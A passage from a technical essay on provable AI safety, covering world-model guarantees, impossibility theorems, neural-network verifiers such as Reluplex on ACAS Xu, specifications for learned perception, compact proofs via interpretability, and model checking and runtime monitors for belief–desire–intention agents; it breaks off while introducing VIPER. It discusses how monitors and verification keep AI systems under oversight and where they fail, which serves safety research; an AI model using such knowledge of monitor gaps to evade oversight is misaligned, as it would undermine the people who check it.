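Even a perfect model of the laws of physics wouldn't be enough without data about the starting conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that can't be deduced from physics alone. They propose to infer these facts from observations, with a conservative allowance for uncertainty. That is sensible, but the guarantee then depends on a statistical estimate and on whether the allowance was large enough.

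It may be impossible to build an accurate and readable model of a person. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model could instead list a range of possible human behaviours, and the verifier would have to show that the specification holds for all of them. This works well for the shipping rule, because the shield enforces it whatever the customer writes, but badly for a rule that the agent must never mislead a customer. If the model allows customers to interpret a message in any way, every message could mislead someone, and the verifier could approve the agent only if it sent no messages.

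Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. The first is that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ over n steps. With ε at 1 in 1,000, that lower bound is about 37% after 1,000 steps. Raising it to 99% would require an ε of about 1 in 100,000, and evidence that the error rate is that low.

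Their second reply is that an AI would need an accurate model of the world to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably, so accurate models must be possible. But a guarantee has to cover everything the AI might do, while an attacker needs only one plan that works. The people who have to audit the AI's model may also be unable to read it.

The third reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. I think this is their best reply, and explicit assumptions give regulators something definite to challenge. But it supports writing the assumptions down, not calling the result a guarantee.

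Proofs about physical devices are also hard to apply in practice, because a proof describes a design and a buyer has to know that the actual machine matches it, with no hidden modifications or manufacturing defects. Tegmark and Omohundro propose sensors that detect tampering and erase the machine's cryptographic keys, but they list provable tamper detection among the unsolved problems.

### Does a world model only move the problem?

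Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool that tests programs by generating inputs and checking whether stated properties hold. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools to analyse usefully. Treating the parameters as exact real numbers would simplify the mathematics, but computers round them, which causes bugs in practice.

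Dalrymple and colleagues can avoid much of this objection because their scheme doesn't require proofs about the weights. The verifier can check each output instead, as the shield does with each shipping call. The objection still applies to any advance guarantee about what the network will do.

His second argument is that the world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather they spent the time working out directly what could go wrong and why.

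Moving a problem is worthwhile if it becomes easier to solve. In the shop example, a question about everything a language model might write becomes a question about how often a payment service makes mistakes, which the shop can answer from its bank statements. For a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, the new question is how advice affects people across a whole society, which is no easier to answer. Hatfield-Dodds's objection is therefore strong for open-ended systems but weak for narrow ones. He thinks proving that synthesised DNA is safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

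He supports using AI to write formally verified software, but objects to people offering it as a substitute for work on the safety of general AI. He expects learned systems to keep outperforming explicit programs at the tasks that suit machine learning best, and people to keep using them for that reason. Tegmark and Omohundro expect explicit programs to perform as well. They think neural networks are special because they learn well, and that ordinary code could run what the networks have learned just as efficiently. Extracting programs from trained networks would test this.

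Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that AI would remain only a tool. Someone can ask a tool which action would be best, have a robot carry out the answer, and repeat. The tool is then part of an agent, and a proof about the tool's code may not cover what the agent does.

### Where to write the specification

Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist who builds verified systems, is more optimistic about large proofs. A program depends on a programming language, a compiler and a processor, and each connection between them has a specification that may contain mistakes. For example, a program might read the 101st element of a list of 100. The programmer may assume that this returns a harmless default value, while the compiler's specification allows anything to happen. Separate proofs of the program and the compiler could both succeed, but the combination could still fail.

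In *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope*, Chlipala explains that a single proof of the whole stack fails if two layers disagree in a way that affects the final result. If the proof succeeds, any mistakes in the intermediate specifications don't matter for that result, so people need to trust only the top specification, the bottom one and the proof checker. Chlipala's group has produced such a proof for a lightbulb controlled over the internet, covering the digital parts from the application down to the hardware design. Having less to trust is an advantage of verifying more of a system, but such proofs have so far assumed perfect knowledge of the bottom level.

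Chlipala also asks what the top specification for an aligned AI should be about. Most writers on alignment assume that it should be about human values. He objects that human values are very complicated, and that a complicated specification is the greatest risk in any verification project, partly because every pair of requirements may interact. He also questions why the specification should focus on individual humans rather than another level of organisation in living things. He suggests that it might not need to mention humans at all, and that a model of them could be an intermediate layer within the proof.

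Intermediate specifications can drop out of a software proof because the top one already covers everything that the people who wrote it care about. Suppose the shop's top specification were "the shop makes a profit". A proof would then protect customers only as far as profit required treating them well. If people care about humans for their own sake, the top specification has to protect them, whether or not it mentions them by name. Chlipala concedes that it may be too difficult to avoid complex models of humans.

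A more modest version of the idea already works for some machines. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that engineers can define safety for a whole self-driving car even when they can't define correct behaviour for its object detector. "The car doesn't hit anyone" is easier to state than a definition of a pedestrian in pixels. To prove that the car is safe, though, engineers still need an assumption about how often the detector misses people.

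### Two impossibility theorems

Two recent papers claim that guarantees for general AI are impossible in principle. In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) consider systems that answer questions or abstain. They call a system safe if it never gives a false answer, trusted if people assume it is safe, and an AGI if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. They prove that no system can be all three.

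In the simplest version of the proof, a program asks the AI whether the program itself always stops. If the AI answers "yes", the program runs forever. If it gives any other answer, including "don't know", the program stops. A "yes" would be false, so a safe AI never gives it, and the program stops. Anyone who assumes that the AI is safe can use this reasoning to prove that the program stops. A human can therefore solve a problem that the AI can't, because the AI can never answer "yes".

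The proof is correct, but its definitions of "safe" and "AGI" differ greatly from what engineers mean by those terms. A system that gives a terrorist accurate instructions for making nerve gas counts as safe, while one that makes a single harmless arithmetic mistake does not. The definition of AGI is just as strict, since failing one self-referential puzzle disqualifies a system that can do everything else. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems, and that looser definitions may be good enough in practice.

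They also rule out some simple workarounds. Training a new system to solve the puzzle doesn't help, because the new system has a puzzle of its own. Versions of the theorem also hold for finite problems with time limits and for systems that give probabilities accurate to within 0.25. But none of this rules out the kind of guarantee Dalrymple and colleagues want, because their verifier only has to approve some useful systems and may return "don't know" for the rest.

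*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) defines an alignment property as any set of computable functions that includes some and excludes others. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has such a property. The difficulty remains when only finite systems are considered. An algorithm can check any one of them, given enough time, but none can decide whether a property holds across all possible finite systems.

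By this definition, "returns 7 when given 3" is an alignment property, so the result applies to spreadsheets as well as AGI. Like Rice's theorem, it allows a verifier that sometimes rejects safe programs, such as Tegmark and Omohundro's processors, which run only code that comes with a proof. Omohundro replies to arguments from undecidability that people who design their own software to be verifiable don't need to verify arbitrary software.

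The paper's more original part is about systems that modify themselves. It proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its next modification will leave its safety status unchanged. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing.

That conclusion is too strong. The theorem assumes a method of self-modification that turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. A system could instead be allowed to install a new version only with a proof that the new version is safe. If the first version is safe and the proof checker is sound, every later version is safe too, and the system's behaviour can keep changing. Gumbau Mezquita treats proof-carrying code as a sacrifice of generality or speed, which is fair because the system has to forgo every improvement it can't prove safe. The theorem doesn't establish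 how much the system would lose in practice.

### Questions that need measurements

Argument is enough to establish that a conclusion doesn't follow from a theorem, or that a proof about a model isn't a proof about the world. It isn't enough to settle how much performance people would lose by replacing a network with verified code, how often a world model's assumptions fail in use, or whether AI will become as useful for building models and specifications as for finding proofs. Critics of guaranteed safety expect modelling to remain the bottleneck even if theorem provers get faster.

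## Computer proofs about neural networks and the specifications they lack

Some of these measurements already exist for small neural networks. Programs called verifiers can prove that a trained network has a property for every input in a region, and an annual competition records which networks and properties they can handle. This work also shows which properties people can and can't write down for a learned component.

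### How a verifier covers every input

Each unit in a neural network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and then applies a simple function. A common choice is `ReLU(z) = max(0, z)`, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. A region usually contains infinitely many inputs, so a verifier can't test them one at a time. Instead, it treats the network as a set of equations and searches for an input that breaks the property. The search ends with a counterexample, a proof that there isn't one, or a timeout.

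Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1, two ReLU units, and the output `y = ReLU(x + 3) − ReLU(2x)`. The property is that y is always greater than 1.

If the network had only weighted sums, linear programming could settle the question, since it quickly decides whether a set of linear equations and inequalities has a solution. A ReLU isn't linear, but it has two linear cases. It is active and returns its input when the input is positive, and it is inactive and returns 0 when the input is negative. Two ReLUs give four combinations of cases, which the verifier could check one by one.

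Bounds reduce the number of cases the verifier has to check. Since x is at least −1, `x + 3` is at least 2, so the first unit is always active and the verifier can replace it with `x + 3`. Only the second unit needs a split. If it is active, x is at least 0 and y = 3 − x. If it is inactive, x is at most 0 and y = x + 3. In both cases y is at least 2, so the property holds.

A better bound avoids even this split. On this region, `ReLU(2x)` never exceeds `x + 1`, the straight line that joins its values at the two ends. So y is at least `(x + 3) − (x + 1)`, which is 2. The line is loose in the middle. At x = 0 it allows the second unit to reach 1, but the unit's true value there is 0. In a deep network, this slack builds up across layers, and the verifier has to split more units to remove it.

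Splitting takes a lot of computation, because a network with 300 ReLU units has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 10⁹⁰. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) prove that the verification problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method avoids exponential time on the hardest cases. Their proof builds logical formulas out of ReLUs. For example, if q₁, q₂ and q₃ are each 0 or 1, then `1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)` is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise, so it computes a logical "or".

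The verifier Reluplex delays splitting units for as long as possible. It lets a unit's input and output be temporarily inconsistent, repairs the inconsistency, and splits the unit only after five repairs. In experiments with Reluplex, splitting about 10% of the units was often enough for the bounds to settle the rest.

### The aircraft networks

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that gives unmanned aircraft turning advice to avoid collisions. The original design looked up this advice in a table of over 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Engineers replaced the table with 45 neural networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes.

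Each network has 300 ReLU units in six hidden layers. Its inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (ρ), the angle to it (θ), its relative heading (ψ) and the speeds of the two aircraft. Its outputs are scores for five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right. The advice with the lowest score wins. One of the properties is about an aircraft directly ahead and approaching:

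`1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960  ⟹  "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score`

Distances are in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second. This property applied to 42 networks, and Reluplex proved it for all of them in just under eight hours in total.

The other nine properties gave mixed results. One covered such a large region that Reluplex ran out of time. Another was false, and the counterexample confirmed a disagreement with the original table that simulations had also shown. A third stated that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. It failed for 35 of 36 networks, but the mistake was in the specification. Katz and colleagues report that the failures were later judged acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice.

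All ten properties concern a single piece of advice, but avoiding a collision depends on a sequence of advice and on how the aircraft move. Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed that sequence in a 2022 paper, *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*. They assumed perfect sensors and an intruder that flies straight, and still found encounters that end in a collision. The networks had passed most of the earlier checks, but none of those checks tested whether the system prevents collisions.

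### Stable answers and right answers

The inputs to ACAS Xu are distances, angles and speeds, so an engineer can state what the advice should be in terms of them. For networks that classify images, researchers usually prove local robustness instead, which means that small changes to an input don't change the answer. Tiny changes that a person would hardly notice can make an image classifier give a wrong answer. A network N is locally robust at an input x, within a distance δ, if

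`for every x′:  ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ δ  ⟹  N(x′) = N(x)`

Here `‖x′ − x‖∞` is the largest change to any single input value, such as the brightness of one pixel. For one input to an ACAS Xu network, Reluplex found a change of at most 0.05 that altered the advice, and proved that no change of up to 0.025 would.

The formula doesn't include the correct label, so a detector that labels a photograph of a pedestrian "road" is robust at that photograph if it gives every slightly altered copy the same label. A network that labels every image "road" is robust at every image, for every δ.

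Researchers can replace `N(x)` with the correct label, but a person must then label each image, and the proof covers only the neighbourhoods of the labelled images. Researchers must also assume that the correct label stays the same throughout each neighbourhood, which is reasonable only if δ is small.

A global version of robustness requires that any two inputs within δ of each other, not just those near particular images, produce outputs within ε of each other. This is a hyperproperty because it compares two runs. Katz and colleagues checked it by running two copies of the network side by side, but proved it only for small networks.

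### What verifiers handled in 2026

The competition report by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, lists 13 tools and 3,618 problems in 30 benchmarks. A year earlier there were 8 teams and 25 benchmarks, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. These are some of the networks from 2026:

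| Network | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | The advice suits the situation |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Local robustness |
| Image classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Local robustness |
| Image generators joined to a second network that judges their images | 0.5–68 million | 5 | The vehicle appears at about the requested distance |
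| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | From one pixel to all 150,528 values | Local robustness |

The table lists what the organisers set, not what every tool solved. ACAS Xu gives some idea of how much faster the tools have become. In 2017, Reluplex took about 110 hours to prove one property for 41 of the networks, and timed out on the other four. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds per problem.

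The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. If only five inputs to an image generator vary, a verifier can divide the input region into small boxes and bound the output on each, even if the generator has 68 million parameters. That doesn't work when 3,072 pixel values vary at once.

Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are still difficult to verify. The two vision transformers in the table have only two or three layers, and their designers replaced one standard component to make verification easier. Their accuracy on small photographs is about 60% and 62%. The property allows each colour value to change by at most 1/255, a single step of brightness in an ordinary digital image.

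The benchmark closest to language contains text classifiers, such as one that detects whether someone is asking if they are talking to a robot. A separate transformer first turns the sentence into numbers, and the verifier analyses only a small network of about 4,000 parameters that reads 30 of those numbers. Each problem covers the smallest box that contains the encodings of one sentence and its paraphrases. Some points in the box may not correspond to any sentence, and a new paraphrase may fall outside it. None of the 30 benchmarks involves verifying a model that writes text, which supports Hatfield-Dodds's view that language models are too large for these tools.

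Ladner and colleagues also report results for six image classifiers trained to make robustness proofs easier. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, tried to prove each network's robustness around each of 10,000 test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It ran out of time on 5% of the images overall and on 14% for the worst network.

One of these networks labelled 84% of the images correctly, but was both correct and provably robust to changes of up to 2/255 on only 66%. The same kind of network, trained for changes of up to 8/255, scored 57% and 35% on these two measures. Networks trained only for accuracy label over 95% of the same images correctly, so the networks trained to be provably robust are considerably less accurate.

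### Can the verifiers be wrong?

Tegmark and Omohundro's case for proofs relies on a checker so small that people can trust it. Neural-network verifiers are large programs, and many use rounded arithmetic for speed. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that Reluplex's safeguards against rounding errors don't guarantee a correct result. The competition accepts a tool's claim that a property holds unless another tool produces a valid counterexample.

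In earlier years, the organisers allowed a small tolerance when they checked counterexamples. Two tools could give opposite answers and both count as correct, because one proved the original property while the other found a counterexample to a slightly different one. The 2026 rules largely remove this problem by checking inputs exactly, but cases very close to the boundary still depend on how a particular program rounds numbers.

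One benchmark tests the verifiers themselves. It turns 100 logic puzzles with known answers into ReLU networks, much as Katz and colleagues did in their NP-completeness proof. Such tests matter more as AI writes more of the tools. Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, took two months of work with the coding assistant Claude Code, and its strong result doesn't make its code easier to trust.

### What is a pedestrian, in pixels?

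Even faster and more reliable verifiers would need a specification to check a network against. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) ask what the specification would be for the part of a self-driving car that distinguishes humans from other objects. A verifier would need a formula that is true of exactly those images that show a human.

Nobody has a formula that determines from pixel values whether a camera image shows a person. A person may be walking, crouching, carrying a large box or half hidden behind a van. The pixel values change with any movement or change in the light, so a condition on individual pixels would fail as soon as the person took a step. If engineers could write a formula that worked in all these cases, they could run it on the image and wouldn't need the network.

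For many programs, the specification is much simpler than the program. It is easy to state that a list is in order, even if the algorithm that sorts it is complicated. But for pedestrian detection, writing the specification seems to be as hard as the task itself.

A single image may not contain enough information to determine whether a pedestrian is present. A life-size photograph of a woman on a bus shelter could produce the same pixels as a real woman standing in the same place, so no formula about the image alone can be right in both cases. ACAS Xu avoids this problem because other equipment has already measured the distance and angle to the other aircraft, and the proofs about its networks take those measurements as given.

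*An Epistemic Approach to the Formal Specification of Statistical Machine Learning* (Kawamoto, 2020) develops a logic for stating requirements on classifiers. Kawamoto also concedes that some properties, such as whether an image shows a panda, can't be defined mathematically. The logic can use "panda" as a proposition, but it still needs a labelling function from outside it to determine when the proposition is true.

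### Rules for the whole car

Like Dalrymple and colleagues, Seshia and colleagues would specify the whole car instead of the detector. Their example is a rule that a moving car must keep a minimum distance from every object.

Such a rule helps determine which of the detector's mistakes matter. Suppose a car travels at 15 metres per second and needs 15 metres to stop. If a pedestrian stands 30 metres ahead, the car can travel for one second before it has to brake. With a camera that takes 30 images a second, the detector can miss her in 29 of them and the car can still stop, so a proof for the car needs much less than a perfect detector.

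But the rule does need the detector to find the pedestrian in time, which again raises the question of what counts as a pedestrian. This requirement is easy to check in a simulator, because the program placed the pedestrian and has her exact position, but on a real street the car has only its sensors. Monitoring the perception system in use can reveal some of its failures, but not all. A system-level rule therefore does without a specification of the learned component but needs a model of that component's errors.

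### Specifications from data

Seshia and colleagues also suggest that an approximate specification of a learned component, inferred from its behaviour or from other evidence, may be good enough for testing. *AutoSpec* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) generates such specifications from labelled data. It trains a decision tree, which divides the possible inputs into boxes using a series of tests, such as whether the first value is below 0.5. Each box becomes a rule. For a classification task, the rule is that every input in the box should get the most common label among the training examples there.

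The paper tests the rules on new data. Precision is the share of points covered by the rules whose true labels agree with them. Recall is the share of points covered by a rule, after excluding points that contradict one. The paper compares AutoSpec with rules written by people and with a simple grid of equal boxes.

| Task | Inputs | Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting network speed | 4 | Human rules | 89.62% | 38.86% |
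| Predicting network speed | 4 | Grid | 77.60% | 99.48% |
| Predicting network speed | 4 | AutoSpec | 71.89% | 99.97% |
| Detecting intrusions | 78 | AutoSpec | 99.96% | 100% |
| Identifying radio beams | 4,096 | AutoSpec | 43.22% | 100% |

Precision is more informative here than the near-perfect recall, because the boxes of a decision tree cover the whole input space by construction. On the radio task, the rules contradict the true label more often than they match it, so a network that always gave the right answer would violate them more often than not. The 4,096 inputs are also far fewer than a typical camera image has.

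On the speed task, the human-written rules were more precise than AutoSpec's but covered far fewer cases, and the simple grid had higher precision than AutoSpec with almost the same recall. AutoSpec's clear success was intrusion detection, where there were too many inputs for people to write rules and the grid ran out of time.

Jin and colleagues also certify the accuracy of each rule. With probability 1 − δ, a rule's true accuracy is at most `√(ln(1/δ) / 2N)` below its measured accuracy on N data points. For 50,000 points and 95% confidence, this margin is about 0.55 percentage points.

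This is much weaker than it sounds, because every data point outside a rule's box counts as a success for that rule. If a box contains 1% of the data and the rule is wrong about all of it, the rule is still 99% accurate by this measure. So every AutoSpec rule on the radio task could satisfy its certified bound even though the precision of the whole rule set was 43%. The bound also assumes that the rule was chosen independently of the data used to certify it, but AutoSpec uses the same data for both.

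The rules can still be useful for finding suspicious behaviour. A verifier compared a small speed-prediction network with the generated rules and found an input where the speed had been rising steadily but the network predicted a sharp fall. An engineer would want to look at that. But the rules are themselves a learned model, even if a more readable one, so a disagreement doesn't show which of the two is wrong. (Decision trees extracted from a trained network raise a different question, since there the proof is about the tree that will actually run.)

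In *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024), Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues derive rules from the older, hand-written algorithms that a network is meant to replace. For video streaming, they collect the choices that several established algorithms make under similar conditions. If all of the algorithms avoid some option, such as the lowest video quality, the network should avoid it too. These algorithms have been tested in practice for years, so their agreement is better evidence of how a network should behave than a pattern in a dataset. But a strict rule could forbid the very improvements over the old algorithms that engineers hope to get from a network, so Chaudhary and colleagues treat their rules as guidance.

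### Specifications from people and statistics

No established algorithm can serve as a reference for recognising pedestrians, but people can. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Boyue Caroline Hu and colleagues (2022) propose that a change to an image shouldn't affect the system's decision if it doesn't affect a person's. They measured how well about 2,000 people recognised images after eight kinds of alteration, and used the results to set requirements for 13 image classifiers.

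This gives a much better reason for choosing the size of δ. Hu and colleagues base their limits on what people can still recognise, whereas a verifier can prove robustness to changes of 1/255 even if that number doesn't matter to anyone. However, their requirement depends on the people and images in the experiment, including any mistakes those people made. They also check the classifiers only on samples of altered images, so they don't prove that the classifiers meet the requirement.

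A statistical specification drops the demand that the system be right every time. In Kawamoto's logic, one could write

`pedestrian ⊃ P(0.95, 1] detected`

This means that the detector finds the pedestrian in more than 95% of the examples in a dataset that show one. The formula is exact, and a program can check it by counting. But people have to label the examples first, and the result applies to other streets only if the dataset resembles them.

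An average can also hide a serious failure. If a dataset has 1,000 pedestrians and the detector misses 30 of them, the requirement is met even if all 30 were in wheelchairs. A second formula could set a requirement for wheelchair users, and Kawamoto's logic can express several forms of fairness between groups. But somebody has to think of the group in advance and label its members, just as the shop had to choose its propositions.

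### Understanding a network to shorten a proof

Jason Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, study how understanding a network can shorten a proof about it. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's weights what procedure it has learned.

A small transformer receives K numbers and has to return the largest, a task with an exact specification. The goal was to prove a lower bound on the model's accuracy over all possible lists. With four numbers and 64 possible values for each, there are about 16.8 million lists, so a computer can run the model on every one and calculate the exact accuracy. However, the number of lists grows 64-fold with each additional number.

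The transformer's attention mechanism, which sets how much each number contributes to the output, gives more weight to larger numbers, and the rest of the model copies the number with the most weight. A proof can use this to group lists together. If the model selects the largest number over its closest competitor by a safe margin, it also selects it over smaller ones, so the proof doesn't have to check those separately. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the number of possible values instead of the fourth power. For 64 values, that means hundreds of thousands of cases rather than millions.

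Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on models trained with 151 random seeds and four values of K. Shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds, so a short proof might guarantee much lower accuracy than the model had. Among proofs of similar length, those based on a more faithful account of the mechanism gave tighter bounds. Proof length is therefore a rough measure of understanding. I find this the most interesting part of the work, because a short proof requires somebody to have worked out what the network does, while a brute-force proof can be correct without that understanding.

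The main obstacle is noise. The weights implement the simple procedure only approximately, and their deviations from it have no pattern that a short proof can use. Many of these small errors probably cancel out in practice, but a short proof has to assume that they all make the result worse. These worst-case errors build up from one step to the next, as they did with the bounds on ReLU units. The problem is likely to be worse in larger models, which have more steps.

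Later attempts have tried different tasks more than larger models. In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, Wilson Wu and colleagues (2024) studied networks with a single hidden layer that learn to combine rearrangements of five objects. Their proof took roughly a third as long as brute force and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. Nobody appears to have published a compact proof for a language model in ordinary use. Even with a much better method, anyone attempting one would first have to define a correct answer, which is easy when the task is to find the largest of four numbers but very hard for most of what people ask a language model to do.

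## Programmed agents and programs extracted from learned ones

Correct behaviour is easier to define for an agent whose decisions people programmed by hand. The facts it uses already have names in its code, so a specification can refer to them directly. Researchers have proved properties of such agents in simulated cars and rovers, and have built tools that explain the agents' actions. They have also tried to turn trained networks into programs simple enough to verify and explain in the same way.

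### Beliefs, goals and plans

Many programmed agents follow the belief–desire–intention (BDI) model, which began as Michael Bratman's philosophical theory of practical reasoning. The agent's beliefs are the information it has stored about its surroundings, and they may be wrong. Its desires are its long-term goals. Its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing and the plans it has chosen for them. The program stores all three as ordinary data structures.

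Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems*, give the code of a cruise-control agent for a car. Slightly simplified, one of its plans is

`+!at_speed_limit : {safe, ~driver_accelerates, ~driver_brakes, ~accelerating, ~at_speed_limit} ← +accelerating, perf(accelerate)`

The part before the colon is the trigger, here a new goal of reaching the speed limit. The braces contain the guard, a list of conditions on the agent's beliefs, where `~` means the agent doesn't hold the belief. The steps after the arrow add the belief that the car is accelerating and then accelerate it.

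The agent repeatedly reads its sensors, updates its beliefs, picks an intention, finds a plan whose trigger and guard match, and carries out a step. A program can look up any of these beliefs, just as the shop's order system looks up payment status. But `safe` comes from a separate component that converts sensor readings into facts, and that component may include a trained image classifier.

### Exploring every decision

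The model checker Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) runs the agent's actual program, not a model of it. Whenever the program would read its sensors, AJPF supplies invented readings instead. The cruise-control agent can receive four facts from outside: `safe`, `at_speed_limit`, `driver_accelerates` and `driver_brakes`. Each may be present or absent, so at every reading AJPF continues the program separately from each of the 16 combinations.

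Ferrando and colleagues checked this property, where `B` means "the car believes":

`G(B safe → G F (B safe ∨ B braking))`

Once the car has believed that it is safe, at every later point it must eventually believe this again or brake. As with the invoice rule, no monitor could settle this from a finite trace. AJPF proved the property in about 12 minutes, after exploring 7,378 states.

The proof covers what the agent does given its beliefs. If the classifier outputs `safe` when a pedestrian is in the road, the car may accelerate towards her without violating the property. Ferrando and colleagues therefore claim only that model checking can show an agent never deliberately chooses an option it believes to be unsafe.

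### Asking "why did you do that?"

In the kettle example, the witness couldn't show why the agent shipped early, because the cause lay inside a language model. A BDI agent selects its actions from stored beliefs, goals and plans, so a log of these can contain the reason for an action.

Winikoff (2017), in *Debugging Agent Programs with "Why?" Questions*, defines an explanation of an action as an earlier point in the run where a different choice would have prevented it. Most actions have many such points. His method gives the nearest one, and the programmer can then ask about that in turn. For a step S in a plan, the answer combines four facts:

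1. The agent had the goal that triggered the plan.
2. The plan's guard was true when the agent chose the plan.
3. Every plan listed earlier for the same goal was unavailable or had already failed.
4. Every step before S in the plan succeeded.

Suppose a passenger asks why the car accelerated. It did so because it had the goal of reaching the speed limit, believed that it was safe, and held no beliefs that would have ruled out the plan. It had that goal because the programmer specified it at the start, and it believed that it was safe because the sensor component reported it. The log doesn't record why the component reported this, so when the component is a trained classifier, the classifier's output is left unexplained.

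The method also answers "why not" questions. If the car didn't accelerate, the answer might be that it believed the driver was braking. *Ex-Plan*, a newer proposal, combines the two kinds of question. The user picks an event in the log and names the alternative they expected, and *Ex-Plan* explains why the agent did one and not the other.

Winikoff's method assumes that the agent finishes one plan before it does anything else, but a robot may switch between several. Koeman, Dennis and colleagues (*The "Why did you do that?" Button*, 2019) therefore number each intention and log when the agent creates, selects or changes it. Their prototype also has a dictionary that replaces terms from the code with ordinary phrases, so that people who didn't write the program can understand the answers. A log of beliefs and plans may still leave out what the agent values. In a survey by Winikoff and Sidorenko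 (*Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, 2023), participants were particularly likely to prefer explanations that included this information.

Logging can slow a program enough to change what it does. For BDI agents, a tool can reconstruct the full state from a log of only the changes to beliefs and goals. *Omniscient Debugging for Cognitive Agent Programs* (Koeman et al., 2017) reports that the same tests passed and failed with this kind of logging as without it.

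### One description for the proof and the monitor

Some of the 16 combinations of sensor facts may never occur in practice, and leaving them out makes the proof smaller and faster. Ferrando and colleagues designed a small language for stating such assumptions. For the cruise control, they assumed that the driver accelerates only when it is safe and that the car reaches the speed limit only after the driver has accelerated. The first assumption alone removes four of the 16 combinations. With both assumptions, AJPF proved the same property in four and a half minutes, with 2,947 states.

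If an assumption is false, however, the proof may not apply to the real car. Ferrando and colleagues therefore use the same description to generate both the environment that AJPF explores and a monitor that checks whether the real environment fits the description. Leucker and Schallhart had recommended using runtime verification in this way.

The link between the two is a trace expression, a formula that stands for a set of permitted event sequences. In it, `e : T` means that event e comes first and the rest of the sequence must fit T, and `∨` means "or". Other operators join sequences end to end, interleave them, require a sequence to fit two expressions at once, or ignore irrelevant events. The assumption that drivers accelerate only when it is safe includes this expression for an unsafe situation:

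`Unsafe = (+safe : Safe) ∨ (−safe : Unsafe) ∨ (−driver_accelerates : Unsafe)`

Here `+` means that the sensor component adds a belief and `−` that it removes one. After each event, the monitor replaces the current expression with one for the rest of the sequence, much as LTL progression rewrites a formula. None of the three options begins with `+driver_accelerates`, so if the driver accelerates now, the monitor reports an error. Trace expressions can also describe patterns that LTL can't, such as brackets nested to any depth, although neither case study needed this.

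To test the monitor, Ferrando and colleagues changed the cruise control so that the driver could always override it. The property no longer held in general, because a driver who kept accelerating in an unsafe situation could stop the car from ever braking. But AJPF still proved it assuming that drivers never do this. In the simulator, the monitor reported the broken assumption as soon as a driver accelerated in unsafe conditions, which could make the car crash.

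This example shows that a proof can give little assurance if its assumptions exclude the main danger. The monitor reveals the problem but doesn't brake. It processes each event in about half a millisecond, so a backup system would get the warning quickly, though perhaps too late to avoid a collision.

The second case was a simulation of the Mars rover Curiosity, which patrolled four points and moved its arm and camera mast along the way. AJPF ran out of memory without assumptions, but with nine it finished in 51 seconds after exploring 10,438 states. One assumption was that a command to open the mast always leads to the belief that the mast is open.

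Ferrando and colleagues then made the mast fail in the simulation. The monitor was waiting for confirmation that the mast had opened, so it reported an error when a command to turn the wheels arrived instead. If no command had arrived, the monitor would have kept waiting, as a monitor for the invoice rule would if the rule had no deadline.

In both cases the researchers caused the failure themselves and knew which assumption it would break. The tests therefore show that the monitor works as designed, but not how often it would catch failures on a real road or on Mars. A monitor of this kind also misses any wrong belief that fits the assumptions, such as a false report of `safe`, which breaks neither of the cruise-control assumptions.

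All of this depends on people being able to write the agent's plans. For language models, *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) recommends treating the model as an opaque component and monitoring its outputs. Another option is to train a network and then extract a readable program from it.

### Decision trees from a trained network

In reinforcement learning, a network learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. The resulting rule for choosing an action in each situation is called a policy. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, an algorithm that uses a trained network to teach a decision tree. It works as follows:

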